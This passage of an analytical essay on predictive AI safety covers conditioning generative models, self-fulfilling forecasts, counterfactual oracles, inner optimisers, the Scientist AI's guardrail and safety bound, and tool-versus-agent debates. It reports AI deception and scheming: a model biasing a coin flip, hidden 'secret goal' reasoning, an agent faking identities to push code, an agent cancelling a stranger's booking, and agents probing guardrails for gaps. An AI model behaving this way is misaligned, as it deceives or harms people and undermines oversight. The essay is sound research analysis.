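The first premise is true of a filter that accepts only correct solutions. A prompt usually sets a much weaker condition. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from a well-known research group, the model wrote that it was presenting a full solution and continued in generalities. People often claim to have solved hard problems, so someone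 who uses such a title is most likely exaggerating.

A user could rule out the exaggerator by adding expert endorsements and detailed reviews. The paper recommends such extra observations to exclude jokes and fiction. But these observations also make the whole situation less likely, which again favours the AI author. With enough of them, the best explanation may be that someone is writing a prompt for a language model, and the model might then just continue the prompt.

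For the second premise, there is weak evidence that models infer who wrote a text. An earlier GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by attributing it to "an AI writer". When the researchers put the line about authorship at the top instead, the model named "Sophia" as the author. However, this model had been trained to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

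The same researchers also found signs that such models reason poorly about sources. When asked whether news articles were authentic, one model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But the calculation above depends on the ratio between very small probabilities, and ordinary training does little to make a model estimate these accurately. If a model treats a one-in-a-million event as one in 10,000, its average prediction error hardly changes, but the calculated probability of an AI author falls from 99% to 50%.

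The chess example supports the third premise but not the fourth, since a chess program that plays a brilliant game isn't trying to manipulate anyone. The fourth premise depends on how the model predicts powerful AIs in general will behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, that things may get much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text seems to portray superhuman AIs far more negatively. The experiment with added descriptions of AI behaviour suggests that developers can change these predictions.

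The argument also assumes that the model is predicting a real source, and Marks and colleagues found a clear exception. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model must calculate the odds of a dice roll (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result the correct probability of about 50%.

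Further training doesn't completely remove the predictor. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file. Anthropic considers it an open question whether longer training will make its models less like simulated characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed such a change during 2025, when further training increased substantially.

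For a trained assistant, the calculation probably needs different alternatives, because the author is already known to be an AI and the prior of 0.001 no longer applies. The uncertainty is about which kind of AI would write something so good. In one experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a single sentence about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model continued with making paperclips, a standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories. This supports a mild version of the second premise, but the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves. None of these experiments shows that a request for excellent work is enough to bring out a hostile character.

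### Remedies and their limits

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several ways to keep the predicted author human, or at least harmless, and finds a problem with each of them.

| Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | few useful outputs have such a check, and people may still read them |
| Describe a world where AI progress has stopped | a hostile AI that already exists could have faked the evidence |
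| Train only on text from before powerful AI | this discards data and restricts what users can ask for |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | some will remain, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Describe a world where AIs are safe | the user needs to know how people could have made them safe |

The second remedy fails when the events in the prompt are less likely than a hostile superintelligence having faked them. Suppose the prompt says that a war has destroyed the world's chip factories and that the surviving researchers then solved the problem. If the model gives each event a probability of one in 1,000, together they have a probability of one in a million. If it gives a probability of one in 100,000 to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and has faked the whole story, that explanation is ten times as likely. Adding more detail about the war would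 make the problem worse.

Splitting the task works better, at least in theory. Suppose the problem has three parts, a human has an independent one-in-100 chance of solving each, and an AI that can solve one part can solve all three. If the user asks for everything at once, the probability of an AI author is 99%. If the user asks for each part in a separate conversation, the probability is 1% each time, or about 3% that at least one part has an AI author. This works only if the user leaves the first two solutions out of the third prompt, because otherwise the model would be conditioned on all three successes together. The method therefore fails for most research, where each step depends on earlier results. The risk also grows with the number of separate requests if the model's predictions are uncertain about whether the author is an AI. It stays constant only if the model's predictions are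 certain and only the user is unsure.

The simplest remedy is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have done. This gives up the superhuman results that might make a powerful predictor worth building, though the paper suggests that careful conditioning might still produce the best work that any group of humans could do. It also advises against asking for more than the model can deliver. A user can make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because beyond that point, more ambitious requests make the model more likely to simulate an AI author without producing better work.

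## Whether a predictor can acquire goals of its own

The swindler's goal comes from the letter and disappears when the text changes. A predictor would have a goal of its own if it favoured a particular outcome regardless of its input. Training could produce such a tendency by rewarding forecasts that make themselves come true. It could also, by chance, produce a network that pursues something training never rewarded.

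### Forecasts that make themselves true

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after readers have reacted to it. In their example, this is true of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The variant below moves the highest value to 0.95, so that a published forecast *p* makes the probability of a run

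*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.95).

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The log loss is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The first three forecasts are all perfectly calibrated, but 0.95 has the lowest loss of the three because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Suppose the newspaper tests two models on 100 banks each, one that always forecasts 0.1 and one that always forecasts 0.95, and keeps the model with the lower loss. Even if neither model has a goal of ruining banks, the newspaper will probably keep the second, whose banks will have had about 95 runs instead of 10.

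The last row has an even lower loss, although its forecast is slightly wrong. Raising the forecast above 0.95 makes a run more predictable, and at first this gain outweighs the penalty for overstating the risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it led to.

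For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Training on the results of published forecasts can favour the run, depending on how the developer uses those results. Ordinary gradient descent treats the recorded outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast towards them. If the newspaper first publishes 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.47. A model retrained on the outcomes then forecasts 0.47, and further rounds bring the forecast down to 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.7, the forecast climbs to 0.95 instead. The starting forecast determines which of these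 two values the model reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent of this kind leads to self-consistent forecasts without favouring the one with the best score. Training does favour the run when the developer selects among models by their results, or uses reinforcement learning that credits a forecast with the outcome it helped to cause.

A model may not need to know that it is the forecaster to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* discusses the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting machine from a story by Abram Demski, and suggests that a belief in extremely good predictors could be enough. For example, a model that has learned that the newspaper's forecasts usually come true might look for a number that would be true once printed.

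### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the incentive by sometimes hiding the answer. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. With a small probability, a program withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people do get to read the answer, the reward is zero. Writing *E* for the event that the program hides the answer, the reward is

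*R* = *I*ᴇ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ᴇ is 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*. The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose the probability of a run is 0.08 if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle then answers 0.08, and printing this raises the probability slightly, to 0.09. An answer of 0.95 would score badly because runs are rare in the cases used for scoring, where the newspaper prints nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that state.

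Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would still be correct after publication, is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

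So the oracle's predictions are accurate for a world in which nobody reads them. This makes them useful as warnings, since people who ask about a future danger usually hope to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a version that hides the predictions from readers only within the model the system plans with.

The original design has practical drawbacks. If the program hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. To score a hidden answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment anyway. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second oracle's answer.

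Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that are probably safe to read. This works best for questions where reading the answer hardly affects what happens. But two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer could together produce a dangerous message, even if each half is harmless.

### Inner optimisers

Both of these designs assume that the oracle pursues its reward. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others described how training might instead produce an inner optimiser, a search process inside the network with its own objective. For example, a network might forecast bank runs accurately because accuracy keeps it in use until it can pursue a different objective. Its training loss would look normal until then.

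Hiding 1% of the answers would not reliably stop such a network. It could accept a low score on the hidden answers to influence the people who read the other 99%. A developer can remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts by changing how training uses results. An inner optimiser, however, would arise by accident from the way the network achieves a low loss, and could do so even under a training rule that never rewards it.

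### The Scientist AI

LawZero's proposed predictor, the Scientist AI, is meant to avoid both problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

The first step changes the training data. A program marks each record as either an observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a claim, with its source and date. "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's press office stated on 3 May that the bank is sound", which is true even if the bank is about to fail. This change is also meant to make the model explain the writer's goals, whereas a base model would learn to imitate them.

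The predictor then has to infer a hidden variable, whether the claim is true. In an invented example, the bank is sound with probability 0.9. Its press office would call it sound with probability 0.99 if it is and 0.9 if it isn't. An outside auditor would call it sound with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. A press release calling the bank sound raises the probability that it is only to 0.91, and an auditor's report that agrees then raises it to 0.99. A base model trained on many copies of the press release would mainly learn that "sound" is a likely next word.

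In the second step, a network *Q* learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *P*₀ is a prior over causal models of the world and *D*ₙ is the set of marked records. The training loss is zero only if *Q* agrees with *P*ₙ on every question. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant, such as "the auditor took a bribe". *Q* gives them probabilities, and the system can average over several sets of them. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what the answer will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

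The third requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no update or selection depends on what the model's deployed predictions cause. The newspaper may train its model on an archive of old forecasts and bank runs, from which the model can learn that alarming forecasts cause runs, but it may not publish the forecasts of several versions and keep the version with the smallest error. It can add results that come in after publication to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. Retraining on such records could still lead to 0.95 from a bad starting point, as in the example above, but it wouldn't favour 0.95 for its score. Companies would also have to resist dropping product lines whose forecasts did badly, because that too selects models by their consequences.

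The formal definition of consequence invariance requires symmetry. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, and whenever the predictor publishes a probability between ¼ and ¾ for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Left and right are interchangeable in the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 0.7 at position 3 must forecast 0.3 at position −3. It can't steer the marker toward position 5 from both places, because that would require forecasts above ½ at both. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, and also that a half-trained network will usually break the symmetry because its errors differ between left and right. They therefore require the training process to be symmetric, but not every network it produces along the way.

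### The guardrail and the choice of forecast

Before publishing an answer, the system can ask *Q* what would happen if it published various numbers. This yields the first two columns of the bank table without publishing anything. A guardrail, a check that blocks an output when its predicted probability of harm is too high, then compares publishing with saying nothing. For a harmful event *H* and a proposed answer *q*, it calculates

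Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | do(publish *q*)) − logit *Q*(*H* | do(publish nothing)),

where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and it blocks the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. Here *H* is a run on the bank and α is 0.5.

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Δ | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0 | |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | releases it |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.8 | blocks it |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.4 | blocks it |

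Something still has to choose among the self-consistent forecasts, and any choice affects the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences when choosing, for example by taking the least definite forecast about the future. Here that is 0.6, which makes a run six times as likely as 0.1 does. Bengio and colleagues instead let the surrounding code choose by an explicit, auditable criterion, such as the lowest predicted harm. Their approach seems better here because, although it introduces a goal, the goal is in a line of code that people can read and change. Both approaches require *Q* to be right about the effects of unpublished forecasts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

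### What the safety bound says

Training passes through many imperfect networks before it comes close to *P*ₙ, and some of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when networks have random initial weights, and *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step *t* of training,

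P(the predictor at step *t* is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem is nearly trivial. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most *C* times the initial share, and so at most *C* × *R*, and an average over the bands can't be higher. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that *R* and *C* are small.

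The argument about *R* covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure still seems much too optimistic for a neural network, where errors tend to have common causes. A network that wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone might make thousands of the required errors at once. If one network in a million in some band had learned this, and that was enough to cause the harm, *R* would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can collapse if many networks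 share dangerous errors that the loss hardly penalises.

*C* measures whether training tends to select the dangerous networks among equally accurate ones. It compares only networks with the same loss, so it excludes the enormous effect that training has on accuracy. Bengio and colleagues expect training not to favor the dangerous networks, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal about the effects a network would have once deployed.

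The objection about inner optimisers matters most here. Training might favour a general ability to plan, because planning helps to predict people, and networks with that ability might more often have goals. The reply is that such a network would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, or else reveal its goal in the Explainer's statements. The loss penalises the underestimates, and *C* accounts for any accidental tendency to produce them. But this reply only identifies where an inner optimiser would enter the formula. It gives little reason to think that *C* is small, since an inner optimiser is the sort of common cause that could coordinate thousands of errors.

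Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether signals available during training, such as gradients, predict which of several equally accurate networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If these signals do, *C* could be large. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling is also impractical at low loss, where it matters most, because a network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's.

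The argument also requires that the ideal predictor *P*ₙ be safe behind the guardrail. The rule for single answers doesn't ensure this, because small permitted increases can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.09, the probability of disaster rises from one in a million to 0.8%. If *P*ₙ is safe and training eventually reaches it, the finished system is safe whatever *C* is. The theorem is needed for the networks that training produces before reaching *P*ₙ, which in practice include any network a developer could afford to train.

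### What the bound leaves out

Even with a bound of one in a million, the overall chance of catastrophe could be higher. The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, harms that a single wrong answer could cause, deliberately manipulated training data, or interactions between several predictors. It also measures danger by *P*ₙ, so it doesn't cover hazards that the ideal predictor would fail to recognise.

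In earlier work, Bengio's group tried to bound the true probability of harm with a guardrail that relies on the most cautious theory still plausible given the data. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, objects that this guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. If it isn't, the bound guarantees nothing, and checking that it is may be as hard as checking that the system is safe. The 2026 bound avoids this assumption by using *P*ₙ in place of the truth, but this leaves the same question open in a different form. For accuracy, the new paper still assumes that some causal model in its class is correct, which it defends by allowing models written as computer programs of any length.

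### Can anyone build it?

Marking claims across the internet would require an automated system, and Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't supply an algorithm. When in doubt, the system should mark a record as a claim, so that a mistake usually loses information rather than presenting a falsehood as fact. But then the model would see few plain facts outside science and mathematics, and it might learn to treat "the bank is sound" as another way of asking what people say about the bank. They reply that the Explainer must always include the truth of a claim among its possible explanations, so the model practices judging whether claims are true. They also expect a single fact to explain many sources more compactly than a separate story for each one. This is plausible, but they list it as an assumption for others to test. They concede that a network might also hold beliefs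 it can't express in words.

Another objection is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because recordings alone may not reveal it, as in the game with the prize and the frog. The Scientist AI can learn from other people's recorded experiments, and its designers can add small trials in which a forecast affects the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out more. That is safe but may not be very useful. If one theory implies that publishing a forecast is harmless and the other that it makes a run 95% likely, the average is about 50% and the guardrail blocks the forecast. The effects of a new system's own forecasts are especially hard to predict, because data from before its release contain only rough analogies.

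Finally, a safe predictor would have little influence if ordinary language models were much more capable. Bengio and colleagues argue that marking adds information to the text and removes none, so the same architecture, data and computation should be enough to match those models. One could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking for the probability that a text continues in any way that starts with a given word. They describe equal capability as an engineering requirement that they have not verified. Their argument also establishes only what the predictor could express, not how efficiently it would learn. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals adds computation to each answer. The predictor also must not be trained on the results of its own deployed outputs, although Fornasiere and colleagues would apply a looser standard to the component that generates ideas.

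The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their oracle on the 26 invented companies, and Oesterheld and colleagues ran numerical simulations. The 2026 paper offers proofs and informal arguments but leaves tests of the marking system and of the predictor's caution to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the Scientist AI was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The finished predictor is supposed to start from random weights so that it inherits nothing from a model trained to imitate people. As an intermediate experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on marked data with their objective, which could give some evidence on whether the approach makes a model safer or more accurate.

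## Whether a safe predictor makes for a safe system

Suppose LawZero succeeds, and its predictor honestly estimates the effects of any action, including publishing a forecast. A speculator who has bet against the bank in the earlier example could ask which printed forecast would make a run most likely. The honest answer is a forecast of 100%, which would make a run 97% likely. If the speculator gets the newspaper to print the 100% forecast, the bank will probably fail, even though the predictor has no stake in the bank.

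Three claims therefore need separate support. The first is that the predictor is safe to query, meaning that nothing biases its answers towards a particular outcome. The second is that the system people build around it, with a goal and tools, is safe to run. The third is that the world is safer for having the predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue for the first claim, and for a guardrail on the predictor's answers. They exclude the safety of agents built on the predictor, and misuse by people, from their paper's scope.

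### Reporting a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for keeping AI systems free of goals in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why he wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

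He had sketched a general version a year earlier in an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published it as a transcript). Simplified, the program is:

```
for each action on a fixed list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
report the action with the highest score
```

An agent's program could match a tool's except in the last line, which would carry out the chosen action instead of reporting it. To Karnofsky, this showed that a programmer could easily leave agency out. The user of a tool can look at the predicted consequences, add a constraint and run the tool again.

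Tallinn drew the opposite conclusion from the same program. He said anyone could connect the predictor to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal, such as one that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he was more worried about a person using the tool to gain control of the world.

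Tallinn's thin-layer argument has this form:

1. A strong predictor can be asked which action leads to a goal.
2. A short program can carry out the answer and ask again.
3. Somebody will want to write that program.
4. So the predictor's lack of goals protects people very little.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it also requires that the person who wants the program can access the predictor and that nothing else stops the program once it runs.

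### Getting a plan out of a predictor

Judging a plan is easier than finding one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, illustrates this with the Rubik's Cube in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does to the cube, but by his account it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

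Karnofsky's loop works if the list of actions is short. If a plan has ten steps with 100 options each, the loop has to score 10²⁰ plans. A program could instead query the predictor about one step at a time, which takes only 1,000 queries, but then the answers depend on who takes the later steps, as they did in the card game with diamonds and hearts. Each query therefore has to describe the program, and the predictor has to forecast choices that depend on its own later answers.

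The first premise is true for plans that are short or already known, but less certain for plans nobody has thought of. A builder can reduce the difficulty by having a language model propose candidate plans, as the tree searches did.

The second premise has become easier to accept since 2011. Karnofsky doubted that a program limited to sending packets could accomplish as much as a well-funded person. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent with internet access submitted malicious code to a real public software project. It created fake identities to make the change look independently supported, and pressed the human maintainer to accept it. A program that only sends packets can evidently recruit people. However, the agent's developer had trained it to act, and the low success rate of base GPT-4 in METR's loop suggests that a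 predictor run by a short program, without that training, would have done worse.

### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

A plan can do harm even if the planner has no goal of its own and a person carries it out. Yudkowsky retells a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer gets a perfect score.

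This failure occurs because the program chose its report based on how it would affect the reader. Karnofsky's tool would avoid this by scoring only the treatments and then plainly describing the one that scored highest. But a plain description doesn't help if the user can't check it. Yudkowsky's example is a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, when no human can verify how the protein will fold. Requiring plans that people can understand would exclude many of the most useful ones.

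Advice can also do harm when many people follow it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that route planners change the traffic they are supposed to help drivers avoid. Each suggestion may be good for the driver who receives it, but together the suggestions make traffic worse.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for many goals may be to turn the tool into an agent. The tool is probably the most capable resource its user has, so a good plan will use it. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of meeting an unforeseen obstacle. If the user follows written instructions that fail at the first obstacle, the project succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a program instead queries the predictor after every surprise and overcomes nine obstacles in ten, the project succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or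 about 90%. A tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore recommend handing control to the program.

Armstrong describes the tool as "motivated" to bring this about, but it needs no motive to rank plans. Some commenters replied that a tool told to produce a plan and stop would stop. It would, but the plan could still create an agent. A user could exclude plans that give software lasting control, if the plans are short enough for the user to notice this.

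Systems that succeed at long tasks tend to behave as if they want something, because reaching a distant target in a world full of surprises means returning to the target after each one. This persistence can come from a person, a loop with a written goal, or the weights of a trained network. Success at a long task is therefore evidence that the whole system is goal-directed, but the predictor inside it may or may not be. The source of the persistence matters for safety because a network may learn to pursue something that only resembled the intended goal during training. A written goal isn't learned, so it doesn't carry this risk, though its author may have written it badly.

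### Why people add agency

Branwen's essay gives two reasons to expect people to prefer agents. The first is that human approval is slow. Suppose a program takes a minute to reach a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. If the program becomes ten times as fast, each decision takes 66 seconds instead of 120, so the pair is only 1.8 times as fast. Without the person, a decision would take six seconds, so the owner has more reason to remove the person as the program gets faster.

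Human approval may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to the essay, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Yudkowsky notes that much ordinary software already acts without human approval. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without any input from the driver on that decision. This weakens Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software runs as a tool, although these programs have narrow tasks and few ways to do harm.

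The other reason is that agents can learn faster, because they can choose what to observe. Suppose a learner wants to find at which of 1,024 temperature settings a material starts to melt. It needs about ten tests if it chooses each one, because every test halves the remaining range. If the settings are picked at random, it needs about 1,500 tests on average, because it has to wait until the settings on both sides of the melting point have come up. Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool can.

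The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to recognize when acting doesn't help. It also compares only capability, and an agent that can behave like a tool is not as safe as a tool. Acting does help a system learn, but a builder can often get this benefit without giving the system a broad goal. In a binary search, a few lines of ordinary code can pick the middle of the remaining range, and in a lab, a researcher can approve each experiment. This works less well when learning requires thousands of quick interactions with people or computers, because approving each one takes so much time.

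Developers' choices since 2023 support the third premise. Auto-GPT was a short program that outsiders put around a model, but the large companies have since trained their models to act. Even with excellent predictors, they evidently didn't find a short program sufficient. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes the usual procedure as pretraining followed by three kinds of reinforcement learning, which reward correct reasoning, completing tasks with tools and with other people, and behaviour that human raters approve of. Bengio criticises this approach, but his description agrees with what OpenAI and xAI have said about their own training.

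### The case for a goal in the code

The strongest reply is that people will build agents anyway, and a predictor without goals is the best thing to build them from. When the goal is in the surrounding code, as with the rule for choosing among forecasts, people can read and change it. The speculator's program would protect the bank if its owner replaced "most likely" with "least likely". Nobody knows how to make such an edit reliably in a trained network's weights. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore assigns actions such as searching and using tools to separate code that people can audit.

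Even readable code can be hard to predict. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an agent as unsafe on an input if it ever requests one of a set of forbidden programs. It also defines a "relay", which runs one program and, if that program stops, runs another. A reader can understand the relay at a glance, but if the second program is harmful, they can't tell whether the relay will do harm without knowing whether the first program ever stops. With unlimited memory, no general method can determine this for every program, and on a real computer, finding out may take far too long. A cautious builder can avoid the problem by using only simple code or limiting what the code may call.

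The builder can also check each action before the program takes it. In Lu and Bengio's version, the scaffold proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The harness, their term for the code that controls permissions and tools, can then allow the patch, require a different plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative.

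They also report a case that shows what such a check might prevent. An Australian user asked an agent called OpenClaw, running on Claude, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A predictor would easily have predicted that the request would cancel a stranger's place, but the guardrail would have blocked it only if somebody had counted that as a harm. Ordinary access control in the gym's software would have prevented the cancellation without a predictor.

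That example is typical of their list of recent failures. Of the ten types of failure they describe, two lie mainly in the model, five in the system around it and three in both. Making the predictor honest would not by itself fix weak passwords, excessive permissions or slow monitoring.

### How much an imperfect check helps

An agent can search for errors in its guardrail, as planners did in their world models. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful action in 100, and its errors are independent. If an agent submits 100 different harmful actions, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the harness shuts the agent down the first time the guardrail blocks an action, the probability falls to 1%.

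Under this strict rule, if the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, an agent with 1,000 harmless steps to take has a 63% chance of being shut down before it finishes. The rule also fails if the errors have a common cause, because a harmful action of a kind the guardrail consistently misses will pass on the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that stopping an agent may be unsafe, even though withholding an answer is usually the cautious option. A program that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system can't safely stop, so the builder has to prepare a safe alternative in advance. To keep small permitted risks from adding up, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance for added risk among the actions. If 100 actions are together allowed to raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.5, each may raise them by 0.005, and a risk of one in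 a million grows to at most 1.65 in a million. The builder still has to show that the separate increases add up in this way.

A predictor could judge both its owner's agents and other people's. This may be its most valuable use in the near future, since it doesn't require anyone to give up an existing agent. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio's condition that a predictor used as a guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Some checks need less, since a simple program can detect that an agent is cancelling another customer's booking. His condition seems right for subtle plans, and it means the predictor has to keep up with the best agents.

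### Building an agent from the predictor

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that he had overemphasised the non-agentic side of his proposal. The guardrail for existing agents is only the first stage. For the next, he proposes using the predictor to estimate the probability that a given action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program that chooses among possible actions using these estimates has a policy, and is therefore an agent. Bengio believes that a modified form of training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

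The system's safety depends heavily on how the program uses the predictor's answers. The numbers below for the software patch are invented, and repair and safety are assumed to be independent.

| Action | Repaired in time | No serious harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch now | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Test it on a copy first | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.70 |

A program that picks the action with the highest joint probability of success and safety will install the patch now, despite a 10% risk of serious harm, because the higher chance of success outweighs the added risk. If the program first excludes every action with more than a 1% risk of harm, it will test the patch on a copy instead. Lu and Bengio's design includes explicit thresholds of this kind, so it can avoid trading safety for success. But someone has to choose the threshold, and an owner in a hurry can raise it.

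Evidence for the agent is much weaker than for the predictor. In the interview, Bengio described the mathematics as recent work he had hardly discussed in public. The paper that followed in July lists safety cases for agents built on the predictor as future work. The design is therefore a reasonable proposal without a published proof or a working example. It also has to overcome the commercial pressure Branwen describes, because it requires several predictions and possibly a human decision before each important action.

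### Access and power

Even a well-designed agent is safe only while its owner keeps the checks in place. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. Karnofsky answered the thin-layer argument similarly in 2012, writing that if reckless people will turn tools into agents to gain power, the remedy is security measures to stop them.

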